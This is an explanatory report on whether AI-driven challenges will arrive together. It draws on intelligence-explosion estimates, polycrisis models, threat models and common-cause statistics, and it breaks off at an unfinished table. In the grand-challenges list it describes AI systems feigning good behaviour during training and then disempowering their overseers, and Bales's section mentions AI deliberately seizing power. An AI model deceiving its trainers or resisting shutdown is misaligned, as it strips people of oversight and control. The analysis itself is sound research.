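# Correlated arrival of AI-driven challenges, compared with past periods of multiple crises

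## What does it mean for AI-driven challenges to arrive together?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could confront governments with several hard problems at about the same time, such as new weapons, lost jobs, security systems that no longer work, a few people holding unusual power, and disputes over whether AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration. These problems have little in common except their cause, since each becomes more likely as AI systems grow more capable. Societies have lived through overlapping crises before, during industrialisation and several times since 1900, but it is an open question whether a cluster with a single cause would be different in kind.

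In this report, a challenge is a development that forces a consequential decision, whether or not it has yet caused harm. An AI system that can help design a pathogen is one example. A crisis is a sudden event or series of events, such as an epidemic, that harms many people in a short time and demands an urgent response.

### The intelligence explosion

The concern about timing rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that can do research speeds up its own improvement and technological progress generally. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, and the larger effective research workforce then builds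 better AI systems. Software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

Part of the loop is already running. The AI company Anthropic reports that AI carried out 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 with only broad human supervision, and that the share had reached 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for the loop to sustain itself. Whether they ever will be depends largely on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. If *r* is below 1, good ideas run out faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. The estimates they rely on put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, although the uncertainty ranges for two of the three reach below 1. At the average of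 those estimates, and with AI doing all the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress would rise tenfold in around a year and a half if *r* held steady and nothing else slowed the work. Many things might slow it, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs that take three months no matter how capable the researchers are.

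In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the idea beyond AI research, claiming that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. In that decade, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months.

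They compare two growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to do the same work. It grows so fast because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. While AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, total research effort grows at nearly the AI rate.

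Making a century of progress in a decade takes much more than ten times the research effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or double roughly once a year. Their conservative case assumes that the largest training runs stop growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI reaches parity with humans, or about ten million-fold over ten years. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments, drug trials and laboratory equipment will hold research back. Growth in the conservative case is still about a thousand times that.

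The margin is so wide that the exact growth rate hardly matters. The weak point is the step from thinking to technology. The allowance for physical bottlenecks is a guess, and extra thinking helps little in a field that has to wait for trials it cannot shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This supports the claim but makes it less informative about challenges, because a century of progress concentrated in mathematics would raise fewer questions about weapons or jobs than progress spread as widely as the last century's.

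Mathematics did go first. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day, and AI had fully solved 63% of them, according to figures collected in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved the next month (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

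Another doubt about the 25-fold figure is that it counts cheaper AI as more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that, by this way of counting, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, which is implausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that quality matters, but they think it makes their figure too low, because developers could run fewer but smarter models. That is right as long as models keep getting smarter. If ability stalled near the level of an average researcher while costs kept falling, the figure would be too high.

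They think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and give roughly even odds that AI research on software becomes self-accelerating.

### Ten grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" for the developments that they expect such a period to raise and whose handling would matter most, "forks in the road of human progress". They group them under ten headings:

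- AI takeover: AI systems with goals their makers never intended feign good behaviour during training, then disempower the people who could shut them down.
- Highly destructive technologies: someone builds an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth, a stock that would fit in one large aircraft hangar.
- Power-concentrating mechanisms: a dictator replaces soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, with machines that will not.
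- Value lock-in mechanisms: two states hand the enforcement of a treaty to AI systems and cannot undo it when both come to regret it.
- AI agents and digital minds: legislators must decide whether an AI system can own property, or whether its owner may switch it off.
- Space governance: the first country to mine asteroids on a large scale turns a brief technical lead into a lasting material one.
- New competitive pressures: states that skimp on safety grow faster, and more careful states lower their standards to keep up.
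- Epistemic disruption (damage to how people reason and what they believe): anyone can command the equivalent of an army of skilled lobbyists on behalf of a falsehood.
- Abundance: incomes multiply, and a handful of owners keep most of the gain.
- Unknown unknowns: a conceptual breakthrough, perhaps about consciousness, overturns the way people think about the other nine.

The list is uneven and is more useful as a set of prompts than as a count. Several entries overlap, and one of them, abundance, is mainly an opportunity that societies could waste. Unemployment has no heading, and the worry that workers' share of income will shrink appears under the concentration of power. Many entries are not about AI as such. A treaty on asteroids, for example, concerns property and force, and AI matters only because it would make the question arise decades sooner.

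### Four claims inside "everything at once"

People who say that AI-driven challenges will arrive together may mean that the challenges share a cause, fall in the same period, make one another worse, or come too fast to handle. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

Take two abilities that AI may give to attackers, breaking into computer systems and engineering viruses. They share a cause, because growing AI capability brings both closer. Whether they fall in the same period is another matter, since models might become dangerous in one field years before the other. Suppose that they cross both lines in the same year. The challenges still need not worsen each other, because a wave of break-ins does not make a virus more contagious. (It would do more harm if it shut down hospitals, and causal links of that sort are what turn separate crises into a polycrisis, in which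 several linked crises do different and usually greater harm together than apart.)

The two challenges differ in how quickly defenders can respond. Chan and colleagues argue that in largely digital fields such as computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so defence could keep up, although slow procedures inside organisations may still delay it. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. The two challenges would then share a cause, and perhaps a date, without interacting significantly, and only the biological one would spread faster than people could respond.

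Challenges with a shared cause can still arrive far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences to come late in the process, well after the first AI-assisted attempts to seize power. The useful concept is therefore correlated arrival, which means that challenges fall in the same period more often than they would if each came independently. A common driver makes correlated arrival more likely but does not guarantee it.

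AI-driven challenges can interact through their remedies as well as their harms. Merging all advanced AI development into one project would ease the pressure on rival companies to cut corners, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power. A government that dealt with either problem alone could easily make the other worse.

### Capacity, overload and staggering

Whether challenges come too fast depends on who has to deal with them. An institution's decision capacity is the number and difficulty of decisions it can handle well in a given time. Overload occurs when decisions arrive faster than the institution can handle them well.

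Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry can settle four hard questions a year. If twelve questions arrived evenly over six years, it would use half its capacity. If all twelve arrived in a single year, eight would remain at the end of it, and if none of those could wait, the ministry would have to rush them or leave them undecided. This is true whether or not the questions share a cause. But questions that affect one another take longer to settle, so the ministry may then manage only three a year.

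Staggering means deliberately spacing challenges out, or changing their order, so that fewer need decisions at once. If the ministry could put off eight of its twelve questions, it would get through all twelve in three years without ever exceeding its capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, propose an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would postpone the question until better advice exists. Order can matter as much as spacing. Models that can help with biological weapons are a far smaller problem if good safeguards against misuse come first.

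Institutions already struggle to keep up with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Some rules set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this mismatch to widen because technology would accelerate while human thought and institutional timetables would not, which they call asymmetric acceleration.

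A backlog does not always mean overload. Mathematicians have yet to absorb the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers, and Aaronson expects new uses to follow if and when they do, but the papers can wait without much harm. A government cannot safely delay its response to an engineered virus.

### Two expectations

One view is that these challenges would be harder to handle than any past cluster of crises because AI drives them all. Challenges that would once have come a generation apart would arrive within a few years, leaving society no time between them to recover and learn. AI does least to speed up the slowest responses, such as negotiating treaties, building factories and training officials. Chan and colleagues count this among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion.

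AI also strengthens the people who have to respond to these challenges. AI systems could forecast, check arguments, draft rules, broker agreements and speed up safety research. In the abstract of *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that such tools could help people anticipate the challenges and work together to meet them, if the tools are ready in time. For mathematics, Aaronson mentions the cruder option of handing the understanding over to AI as well, though he would rather keep it human.

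Chan and colleagues state both views, and so do MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think that AI advisers might help a great deal but that the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. The disagreement is about whether AI would do more to speed up the arrival of hard questions or to speed up settling them. If AI made hard questions arrive ten times as fast but only tripled the number a ministry could settle, the ministry would be worse off than before despite having excellent help, whereas with the numbers reversed it would have time to spare.

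The first expectation would gain support if dangerous abilities in unrelated fields appeared within months of one another while backlogs of decisions grew even in agencies that use AI heavily. It would also gain support if attackers got useful tools well before officials did. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that in early 2025 civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. This supports the first expectation only if it lasts, since governments can change their procurement rules.

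The second expectation would be better supported if trials showed that working institutions made better decisions faster with AI, and if defences kept pace with threats outside computer security, especially where they depend on making and delivering physical goods. It would also be better supported if AI abilities arrived unevenly, with years between a breakthrough in mathematics and one in biology. The historical record could favour either expectation, depending on why overloaded decision-makers failed. If they lacked information or staff, AI can provide much of the information and do much of the work. It is less clear how AI could help if they could not agree, or if the few people entitled to decide had too little time.

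Faster research inside AI companies, the best-measured trend, both brings the challenges nearer and improves the tools for meeting them.

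## How do separate crises become linked, and how could AI link them?

Challenges with a common driver do not necessarily make one another worse. One crisis aggravates another only if its effects can spread from one part of society to the next. Researchers who study polycrises have described how this happens, mostly for crises involving banks, harvests and epidemics. Their models fit some AI-driven challenges better than others.

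### How one system falls into crisis

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, divides the causes of a crisis in a single system, such as the world's hospitals or its banks, into stresses and triggers. A stress is a slow pressure that weakens the system, and a trigger is a fast event that tips the weakened system into crisis. Stresses build over years or decades, while triggers take seconds to weeks (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025, *Global Systemic Stresses*). When lightning sets fire to a forest after several dry seasons, the drought is the stress and the lightning is the trigger.

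A system's stability can be pictured as a ball in a bowl. In ordinary times, small shocks move the ball and the sides of the bowl roll it back, much as higher food prices lead farmers to plant more until prices fall. Stress makes the bowl shallower, so a trigger that the system would once have absorbed can throw the ball out. The crisis lasts until the ball settles somewhere. In this model, stress and trigger multiply each other's effects, so neither does much alone; lightning, for example, starts few large fires in a wet forest.

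After a crisis, a system may return to its old state or settle into a new one. If it returns to the old state and that state is still easily disrupted, the next shock will probably cause another crisis. Lawrence and colleagues fear that this describes health care after COVID-19. The virus's jump to humans triggered the crisis, and it did so much damage because people were in closer contact with animals, aircraft carried infections quickly and many hospitals were in poor condition. Health systems then went back to roughly their old state, with the added stresses of exhausted staff and vaccine misinformation. A new state can be worse than the crisis that led to it if it is both harmful and hard to leave. Slavery, for example, caused immense suffering for centuries because it was stable.

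This reasoning can become circular, since anyone can decide after a collapse that the system must have been fragile. Lawrence and colleagues offer a way to check beforehand, because a system under growing stress takes longer and needs more resources to recover from ordinary shocks.

### Paths between systems

The same stress can weaken two systems. An ageing population sends more patients to hospitals and shrinks the workforce that pays for their care, so both health care and public finances become more vulnerable to crisis. This does not mean that both will reach a crisis in the same year.

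A crisis in one system can also create a stress or a trigger in another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments spent heavily to support households and firms, which helped set off the inflation that followed. If the second crisis affects the first in turn, the two form a feedback loop. For example, a pandemic can overfill hospitals, which then treat patients badly and infect some of them, making the pandemic worse. Officials then cannot end either problem without easing the other.

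Finally, a single event can trigger several crises. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions imposed in response disrupted energy and food supplies at the same time.

Governments' options depend on how the crises are linked. Relieving a shared stress helps every system it affects. Governments can limit domino effects by keeping failures from spreading, for example with rules that stop a failing bank from bringing down its creditors. Breaking a feedback loop at any point eases both crises. With a common trigger, there is no link between the systems to cut, so governments have to prevent the event or make each system sturdy enough to survive it.

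Systems can even synchronize without an outside push. Metronomes set to the same tempo but started at different moments will soon tick in unison if they sit on a board that slides freely, because each swing moves the board and the board moves the other metronomes. Crises that arrive together may therefore have influenced one another or may share a trigger, and some simply coincide.

### Finance, energy and food in 2008

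*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) traced such links through the crises of 2008 and 2009. The researchers see three long trends behind modern crises. The human economy has grown very large relative to the natural systems it draws on, connections between societies have become denser and faster, and institutions and technologies have become more alike. This last trend matters because similar parts fail in similar ways, as when one disease destroys a region's only crop.

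Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe crises as developing in two stages. In the slow stage, stresses build up inside separate systems until they exceed what each can cope with. The researchers call this overload, and they apply the term to markets and fisheries as well as decision-makers. If the stresses add up, any one of them can cause a crisis once it is large enough. If they multiply, all of them must be present, so removing one prevents the crisis. A malaria outbreak, for example, needs both the parasite and the mosquito. In the fast stage, triggers tip the overloaded systems into crisis at about the same time, the crises combine, and the damage spreads along the connections between the systems. The researchers call the slow build-up and sudden break a "long fuse big bang" and the spread a "ramifying cascade".

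Before 2008, the energy system was under stress. Demand for liquid fuels was rising 1–2% a year, led by China and India, while oil fields were ageing and each new barrel took more energy to extract. Together these left almost no spare supply. The financial system was under stress from two decades of cheap credit and light regulation. Lenders bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, so they had less reason to check whether borrowers could pay. Rating agencies gave top grades to very poor loans, and the largest banks held similar assets and depended on one another's solvency.

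The two systems were already affecting each other. Cheap credit fed growth in Asia, which raised demand for oil, and it gave speculators money to bet on the oil price. Cheap oil had made both long supply chains and distant American suburbs affordable, and many people in those suburbs drove two hours or more to work.

Between January and June 2008 the price of oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150, and petrol in the United States passed $4 a gallon in early June. In the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, many households could no longer afford both the drive and the mortgage. Defaults soared, and the securities built on those mortgages lost value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks could not tell which other banks were still sound, so they stopped dealing with one another. World trade collapsed, demand for oil fell with it, and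 by the end of the year oil cost less than $50 a barrel. Stopping the slide took trillions of dollars from central banks and the nationalisation of hundreds of banks and firms.

Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, partly because of oil. Modern farms use a lot of energy for machinery, irrigation and fertiliser, so their costs rose with the price of oil. Expensive oil also made it more profitable to grow crops for fuel, which took land away from food. Grain stocks were low and Australia was in a long drought. Then Brazil, India and Vietnam banned food exports to protect their own consumers. Each ban made sense for the country that imposed it, but together they drove prices even higher, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

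The food system recovered quickly at first, as major wheat and maize exporters produced 25–30% more the following year. But Russia banned grain exports after a drought in August 2010, and by the spring of 2011 food prices averaged 20% above their 2008 level. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think this rise probably helped trigger the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010.

The step from petrol to mortgages is the weakest in this account. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crash. Their evidence comes from the economist James Hamilton, who found that in five American metropolitan areas house prices in 2007 tended to rise slightly near the centre and fall where commutes were longer. That fits their account, but the housing bubble was also largest in the outer suburbs. The financial system was also in trouble before petrol reached $4.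 Bear Stearns, another investment bank, needed a rescue in March 2008. Expensive fuel probably did more to worsen the crash than to trigger it. The link from oil to food is better supported, because researchers generally agree that energy costs and biofuels raised food prices, though they dispute how much speculators added.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that energy synchronizes other systems because nearly all of them depend on it. AI could come to play a similar role, but it would do damage by becoming plentiful and capable, whereas oil did damage in 2008 by becoming scarce. Governments can ease a shortage by releasing reserves, but that would not help with a glut.

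*Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 publications on polycrisis and found that most described the links between crises in narrative form. A handful drew maps of the links, and only one used a system-dynamics model, which simulates how quantities act on one another over time. The literature is therefore more useful for identifying possible links than for estimating how strong they are.

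### Is AI a stress or a trigger?

Lawrence and colleagues list 14 stresses that act on nine global systems, and the spread of AI is one of them. They think it strains six of the nine. In infrastructure, hospitals, power companies and supply chains come to depend on software that nobody can easily inspect and that gives hackers new openings. In the economy, AI displaces workers, widens inequality and could make financial markets more opaque and easier to manipulate. Among states, it feeds an arms race that discourages caution, and it gives criminals and terrorists more power to cause global disruption. Within states, it produces misinformation and helps governments watch their citizens. It also strains energy and food systems, because data centres use a great deal of electricity and compete with farms for water.

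AI reaches six systems, and no other stress on the list reaches more, though climate heating also reaches six. The count measures only breadth, as Lawrence and colleagues point out, so cooling water for data centres counts as much as an arms race. It also depends on how they classify effects. They list terrorists using AI to make a pathogen under world order, for example, and health is not among AI's six systems.

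A stress, by definition, acts over years or decades, and many of AI's effects do too. Firms take years to reorganise work around a new tool, and electricity demand grows as fast as companies can build data centres. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) similarly treats technological acceleration as one of four long-run structural forces, alongside climate change, demographic change and shifts in power between states.

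New AI abilities can spread suddenly, because a company can release a model to millions of people in a day. If that model were much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in widely used software, attackers could hit banks, hospitals and power companies within the same few weeks. The release would be a common trigger, like the invasion of Ukraine. This scenario is hypothetical, and Lawrence and colleagues' AI profile contains no example of a release that set off crises in several systems.

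Both readings fit the stress-trigger model, because a trigger is sometimes the last increment of a stress. For example, warming weakens an ice sheet for decades until one more fraction of a degree tips it into collapse. Similarly, growing AI capability would be the stress, and the trigger would be the first release that exceeded what defenders could withstand. The usual advice to worry about stresses rather than triggers would then be less useful, since the same companies control both.

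Unlike a lightning strike, a model release happens on a date that somebody chooses. The developer can delay it, warn the people responsible for vulnerable systems, or give defenders access first, at least if nobody steals the model and no rival releases a similar one. Analysts can track a stress such as an ageing population because it changes slowly. If AI progress becomes as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a stress that once took thirty years to build might take three, which would leave little time to measure it.

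AI can also change the connections between systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability already becoming part of biology, cyber operations and military decision-making. Lawrence and colleagues warn that any complex system becomes more fragile when its parts are too alike, too densely connected or too dependent on a few hubs. All three conditions would apply if hospitals, banks and power grids ran on models from the same two or three companies. A fault in one model would then appear in every system that used it, and systems with nothing else in common would fail together. Different organisations may use different models, however.

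Challenges that involve no harm do not fit these models. For example, no system collapses while legislators consider whether an AI system may own property, but the question can still make other challenges worse by taking up their time.

### Bales's polycrisis threat model

Harms can spread through the people and institutions that respond to them, as well as through markets and infections. Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, builds on this in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A threat model is a systematic account of how a bad outcome could come about. Its three claims are that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent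 dictatorship. Bales does not argue that this will happen or even that it is more likely than not, only that it is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies the ways a mission could fail.

The first claim is the easiest to support. Bales discusses seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new or more widely available weapons, accidents, lost jobs and lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some already occur without AI. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The question is whether AI makes these harms much larger. The list could be divided more finely, and not all of the harms have to materialise.

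Bales mentions a couple of possible interactions between the seven harms. Hackers could make it harder to keep weapons knowledge secret, and inequality could alienate people, who then become more receptive to disinformation. Going through all 21 pairs would be slow and would produce a list of guesses. Bales looks instead for harms that weaken society's general ability to respond to challenges, since these would aggravate all the others. There are four mechanisms by which this could happen.

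The first runs through the social contract. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people will try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and gain a share of power. Most will fail, and some of those who fail will turn against the system and win support from people alienated by inequality. The result is chronic unrest, perhaps attempted coups, and a less capable state. Bales takes this account from Peter Turchin and from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who differ on many details. Much depends on how long the economic damage lasts. Economists disagree about whether AI will lower the demand for labour permanently or only while workers learn new skills, and a two-year slump would leave little time for a frustrated would-be elite to form.

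AI harms could also use up society's capacity to respond. Preventing biological attacks, repairing hacked systems and regulating AI companies all take money, staff and attention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain devoted large amounts of governmental, medical and scientific effort to one problem, and at the peaks its health system had little capacity left for anything else. A long series of disasters can also produce disaster fatigue, in which people become defeatist and stop making good use of the resources they still have. This mechanism comes closest to overload in decision-making. It is the most persuasive of the four because the harms do not need to be causally connected. For example, a cyberattack on ports and an unrelated engineered virus would both need the same ministers' attention if they came in the same week.

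Wealthy people, meanwhile, may not notice what is going wrong. Those who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities suffer less from failing public hospitals and street violence, so they have less reason to act, though they hold much of the power to do so. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that insulated elites contributed to the collapse of past societies. But money cannot keep out every harm. A gated community does little to stop a contagious virus, and a cyberattack on banks hurts people with large deposits first. Insulation is therefore a more convincing explanation for inaction on job losses than on weapons.

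The last mechanism is that society could find it harder to agree on what its problems are. AI-generated disinformation could lead people to believe falsehoods and distrust reliable sources, and rapid change makes it harder to stay informed. In early 2025 Bales judged that language models already wrote about as persuasively as people, but that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results. Persuasion may never have been the main obstacle for such campaigns, in which case making it easier would change little. Loss of trust seems the greater worry, because people can come to distrust reliable sources without being persuaded of any particular falsehood.

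Unrest and elite insulation both depend on AI widening inequality. If AI did not widen it, half of the argument that crises interact would be much weaker, but exhaustion and disinformation could still link them.

On the third claim, Bales describes three ways in which a weakened society could end in catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated if a few people or countries control the best AI and use automated armies and surveillance to protect themselves. Humanity could lose control gradually, as competition forces companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as economic output. Or AI systems could seize power deliberately, which would take less ability if people had already given them much power and could no longer organise resistance. Bales calls all three speculative. The argument that crises would interact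 is much stronger than the argument that they would end in catastrophe, because the second requires problems such as a strained health service to lead to something as extreme as a permanent dictatorship.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related argument that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this risk accumulative and contrasts it with the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI system, which she calls decisive. She compares the disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which matter little individually but a great deal in total. In the sequence she describes, a small disturbance spreads through a network, grows as systems build on one another's errors, and finally pushes the whole network past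 a threshold. For example, one faulty AI model might cause failures in the systems that depend on it.

She illustrates this with a scenario for 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hacks of household devices that at first looked isolated have grown into attacks on power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and democracies have adopted mass surveillance. None of these would end civilisation on its own. The scenario shows how these problems could combine, but it is a story, and a careful author could write one in which they stay separate.

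Bales regards the two accounts as complementary. Kasirzadeh combines abstract systems analysis with a vivid scenario, while Bales works in between, describing general mechanisms with some evidence for each. Kasirzadeh's account requires a trigger and a collapse, so it closely resembles the stress-trigger-crisis model. In Bales's account, extreme concentration of power requires no collapse, because society could slide into a harmful arrangement and stay there. Bales worries at least as much about this outcome, the deep new bowl in the earlier picture, as about collapse.

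Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that people who debate AI safety have too narrow an idea of how a catastrophe could happen. That seems right, but the accumulative account is incomplete on timing. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, so her conclusion depends on disruptions arriving faster than societies repair the damage from the last one, and she gives no rates for either. If a serious disruption came every ten years and repair took three years, the damage would not accumulate.

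### Pace, benefits and helpful accidents

Bales assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. Bales thinks that even if this held only briefly before change sped up, getting through that period well might still be important. A full intelligence explosion would violate the assumption and change how much each of the four mechanisms matters. Resentment over inequality takes years to become a revolt, and elites need time to build separate lives, but capacity can be exhausted within a month, as it was in hospitals in 2020. In a very fast transition, then, most of the danger would come from exhausted capacity and confusion about the facts, rather than from social decay.

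Bales also sets AI's benefits aside, on the grounds that the subject is what happens when things go badly, and that harms will dominate in those cases. This is legitimate for a threat model, but the argument therefore describes what a bad outcome might look like, not how likely one is. Estimating the likelihood would require counting AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, better detection of phishing and disinformation, and perhaps more capable governments, each of which works against a specific link in the argument.

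Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would then limit other harms from AI. Homer-Dixon and colleagues consider the more general objection that past crises have often spurred societies to innovate and left them better off. They accept this but reply that societies often miss the opportunity, and that markets, which produce much of the innovation, do badly with problems such as climate change, where nobody owns what is being damaged. They add that past crises usually left parts of the world unharmed, which could then supply money and knowledge for rebuilding. The Soviet Union's collapse was limited in this way. A crisis that spread through systems everywhere would leave fewer places able to help others rebuild.

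*Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) gives some support to the more hopeful side. The model combines researchers' judgments about how 11 global systems influence one another and generates over four million possible states of the world in 2040. Only three are highly stable. One is a future of poverty, violence and authoritarian rule, and more than three million of the other states lead to it. Another is outright collapse. The third has strong democracy, competent government and relative equality. The numbers deserve little weight, because they rest on qualitative judgments and a count of possible states is not a probability. The model is more useful for illustrating that links between systems can keep a good arrangement in place as well as a bad one. For example, competent government could support growth, which in turn could support trust in government.

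To help rather than hurt, an accident would have to be serious enough to get attention and small enough to survive, and people would need to agree that AI caused it, which is harder if disinformation is rife. Regulators would also need time to write and enforce rules before the next emergency. Those rules could be unusually valuable if AI drives several risks at once, since a requirement to test powerful models before release would apply to both hacking and pathogen design. But if accidents in several fields came within weeks of one another, regulators would have to spend that time responding to the emergencies.

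## How can a common cause be told from a coincidence?

If both lamps in a room go out at once, most people suspect a blown fuse, because two bulbs rarely burn out in the same second. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* takes this example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who used it to explain how an improbable coincidence can point to a hidden cause. Crises are harder to judge because some crisis is nearly always under way somewhere, so several will sometimes overlap without a shared cause. A coincidental cluster can do as much damage as one with a shared cause, but it gives no reason to expect the next crises to arrive together.

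### Reichenbach's principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes the principle that if two events, A and B, happen together more often than their separate frequencies would imply, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), then either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. Under this principle, an earlier event that causes both must make each more likely, and A and B must be uncorrelated both among the occasions when that event is present and among those when it is absent.

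Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise, each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Among only the nights with bad food, or only the nights with good food, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't change the chance that the other is.

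Even in this troupe, about one double illness in eight happens on a night when the food was fine. The principle supports conclusions about patterns over many nights, but it cannot settle what caused the illnesses on a particular night. This seriously limits its use in studying crises, because history offers few clusters of them and a single bad decade is comparable to one night.

The principle also suggests that if AI capability is the common driver, then among countries or years with similar capability, an engineered virus should be no more likely where cyberattacks have increased. If it is more likely, something else links the two, such as rivalry between great powers, or one is causing the other. The comparison has to be fairly fine-grained, because capability would still vary within broad groups such as "high" and "low", leaving some correlation in each.

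Two events can be correlated because they overlap, even if neither causes the other. A dart that lands in a small circle, for example, also lands in any larger circle around it. Lists of challenges often contain overlapping items. Job losses and a falling share of income for workers, for instance, are partly the same event. Holding a common cause fixed may also fail to remove a correlation. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical in 80% of runs and releases a pollutant in exactly those runs. The two occur together 80% of the time, instead of the 64% that independence would predict. Clark Glymour, another philosopher, objected that no such factory exists. Meeting Reichenbach's conditions also does not prove that something is a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points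 out.

### Imagining the driver away

For a single cluster, a different test is whether the other crises would still have happened without the suspected driver. If both actors would have stayed well if they had eaten a better dinner, then the dinner made them ill.

One test for a common cause is to ask whether each crisis would have happened by a given date without the suspected driver. The date matters because a driver may bring forward a crisis that would have happened anyway, causing the overlap but not the crisis. For example, AI would only hasten disputes over asteroid mining. The test can also mislead when a second cause would have produced the crisis in the absence of the first. Nobody can rerun history, so the answer is a judgment, which is most convincing when researchers can see what happened in similar places without the driver.

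### The beta factor

Engineers have a practical reason to separate shared causes from chance. A nuclear power plant has spare pumps so that it can survive the failure of one, but the spares don't help if a shared cause disables them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most recent safety studies had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

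The beta-factor model splits each component's failures into independent ones and a fraction, beta, that come from a cause shared with other components. Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If beta is 0.1, which the guide mentions as a cautious first guess, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, or a hundred times as often.

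The IAEA's guide normally treats components of entirely different design as safe from common cause failure, but it warns about different components that contain identical parts. That exception fits AI better than the general rule, because the same model could play a part in events as different as a new weapon and a wave of layoffs. Engineers can estimate beta from records of past failures, but no such records exist for advanced AI, so for now a beta for AI-driven challenges would be an explicit assumption.

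### Eight challenges

Suppose eight challenges each have a 10% chance of striking in a given year. If they are independent, four or more strike together in about 0.5% of years, or once every 200 years. Now suppose one year in ten is a surge year, in which each challenge has a 55% chance of striking, and each has a 5% chance in the other years. The average chance is still 10%, but four or more strike together in about 7.4% of years, or once every 13 or 14 years.

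| | Independent | With surge years |
|---|---|---|
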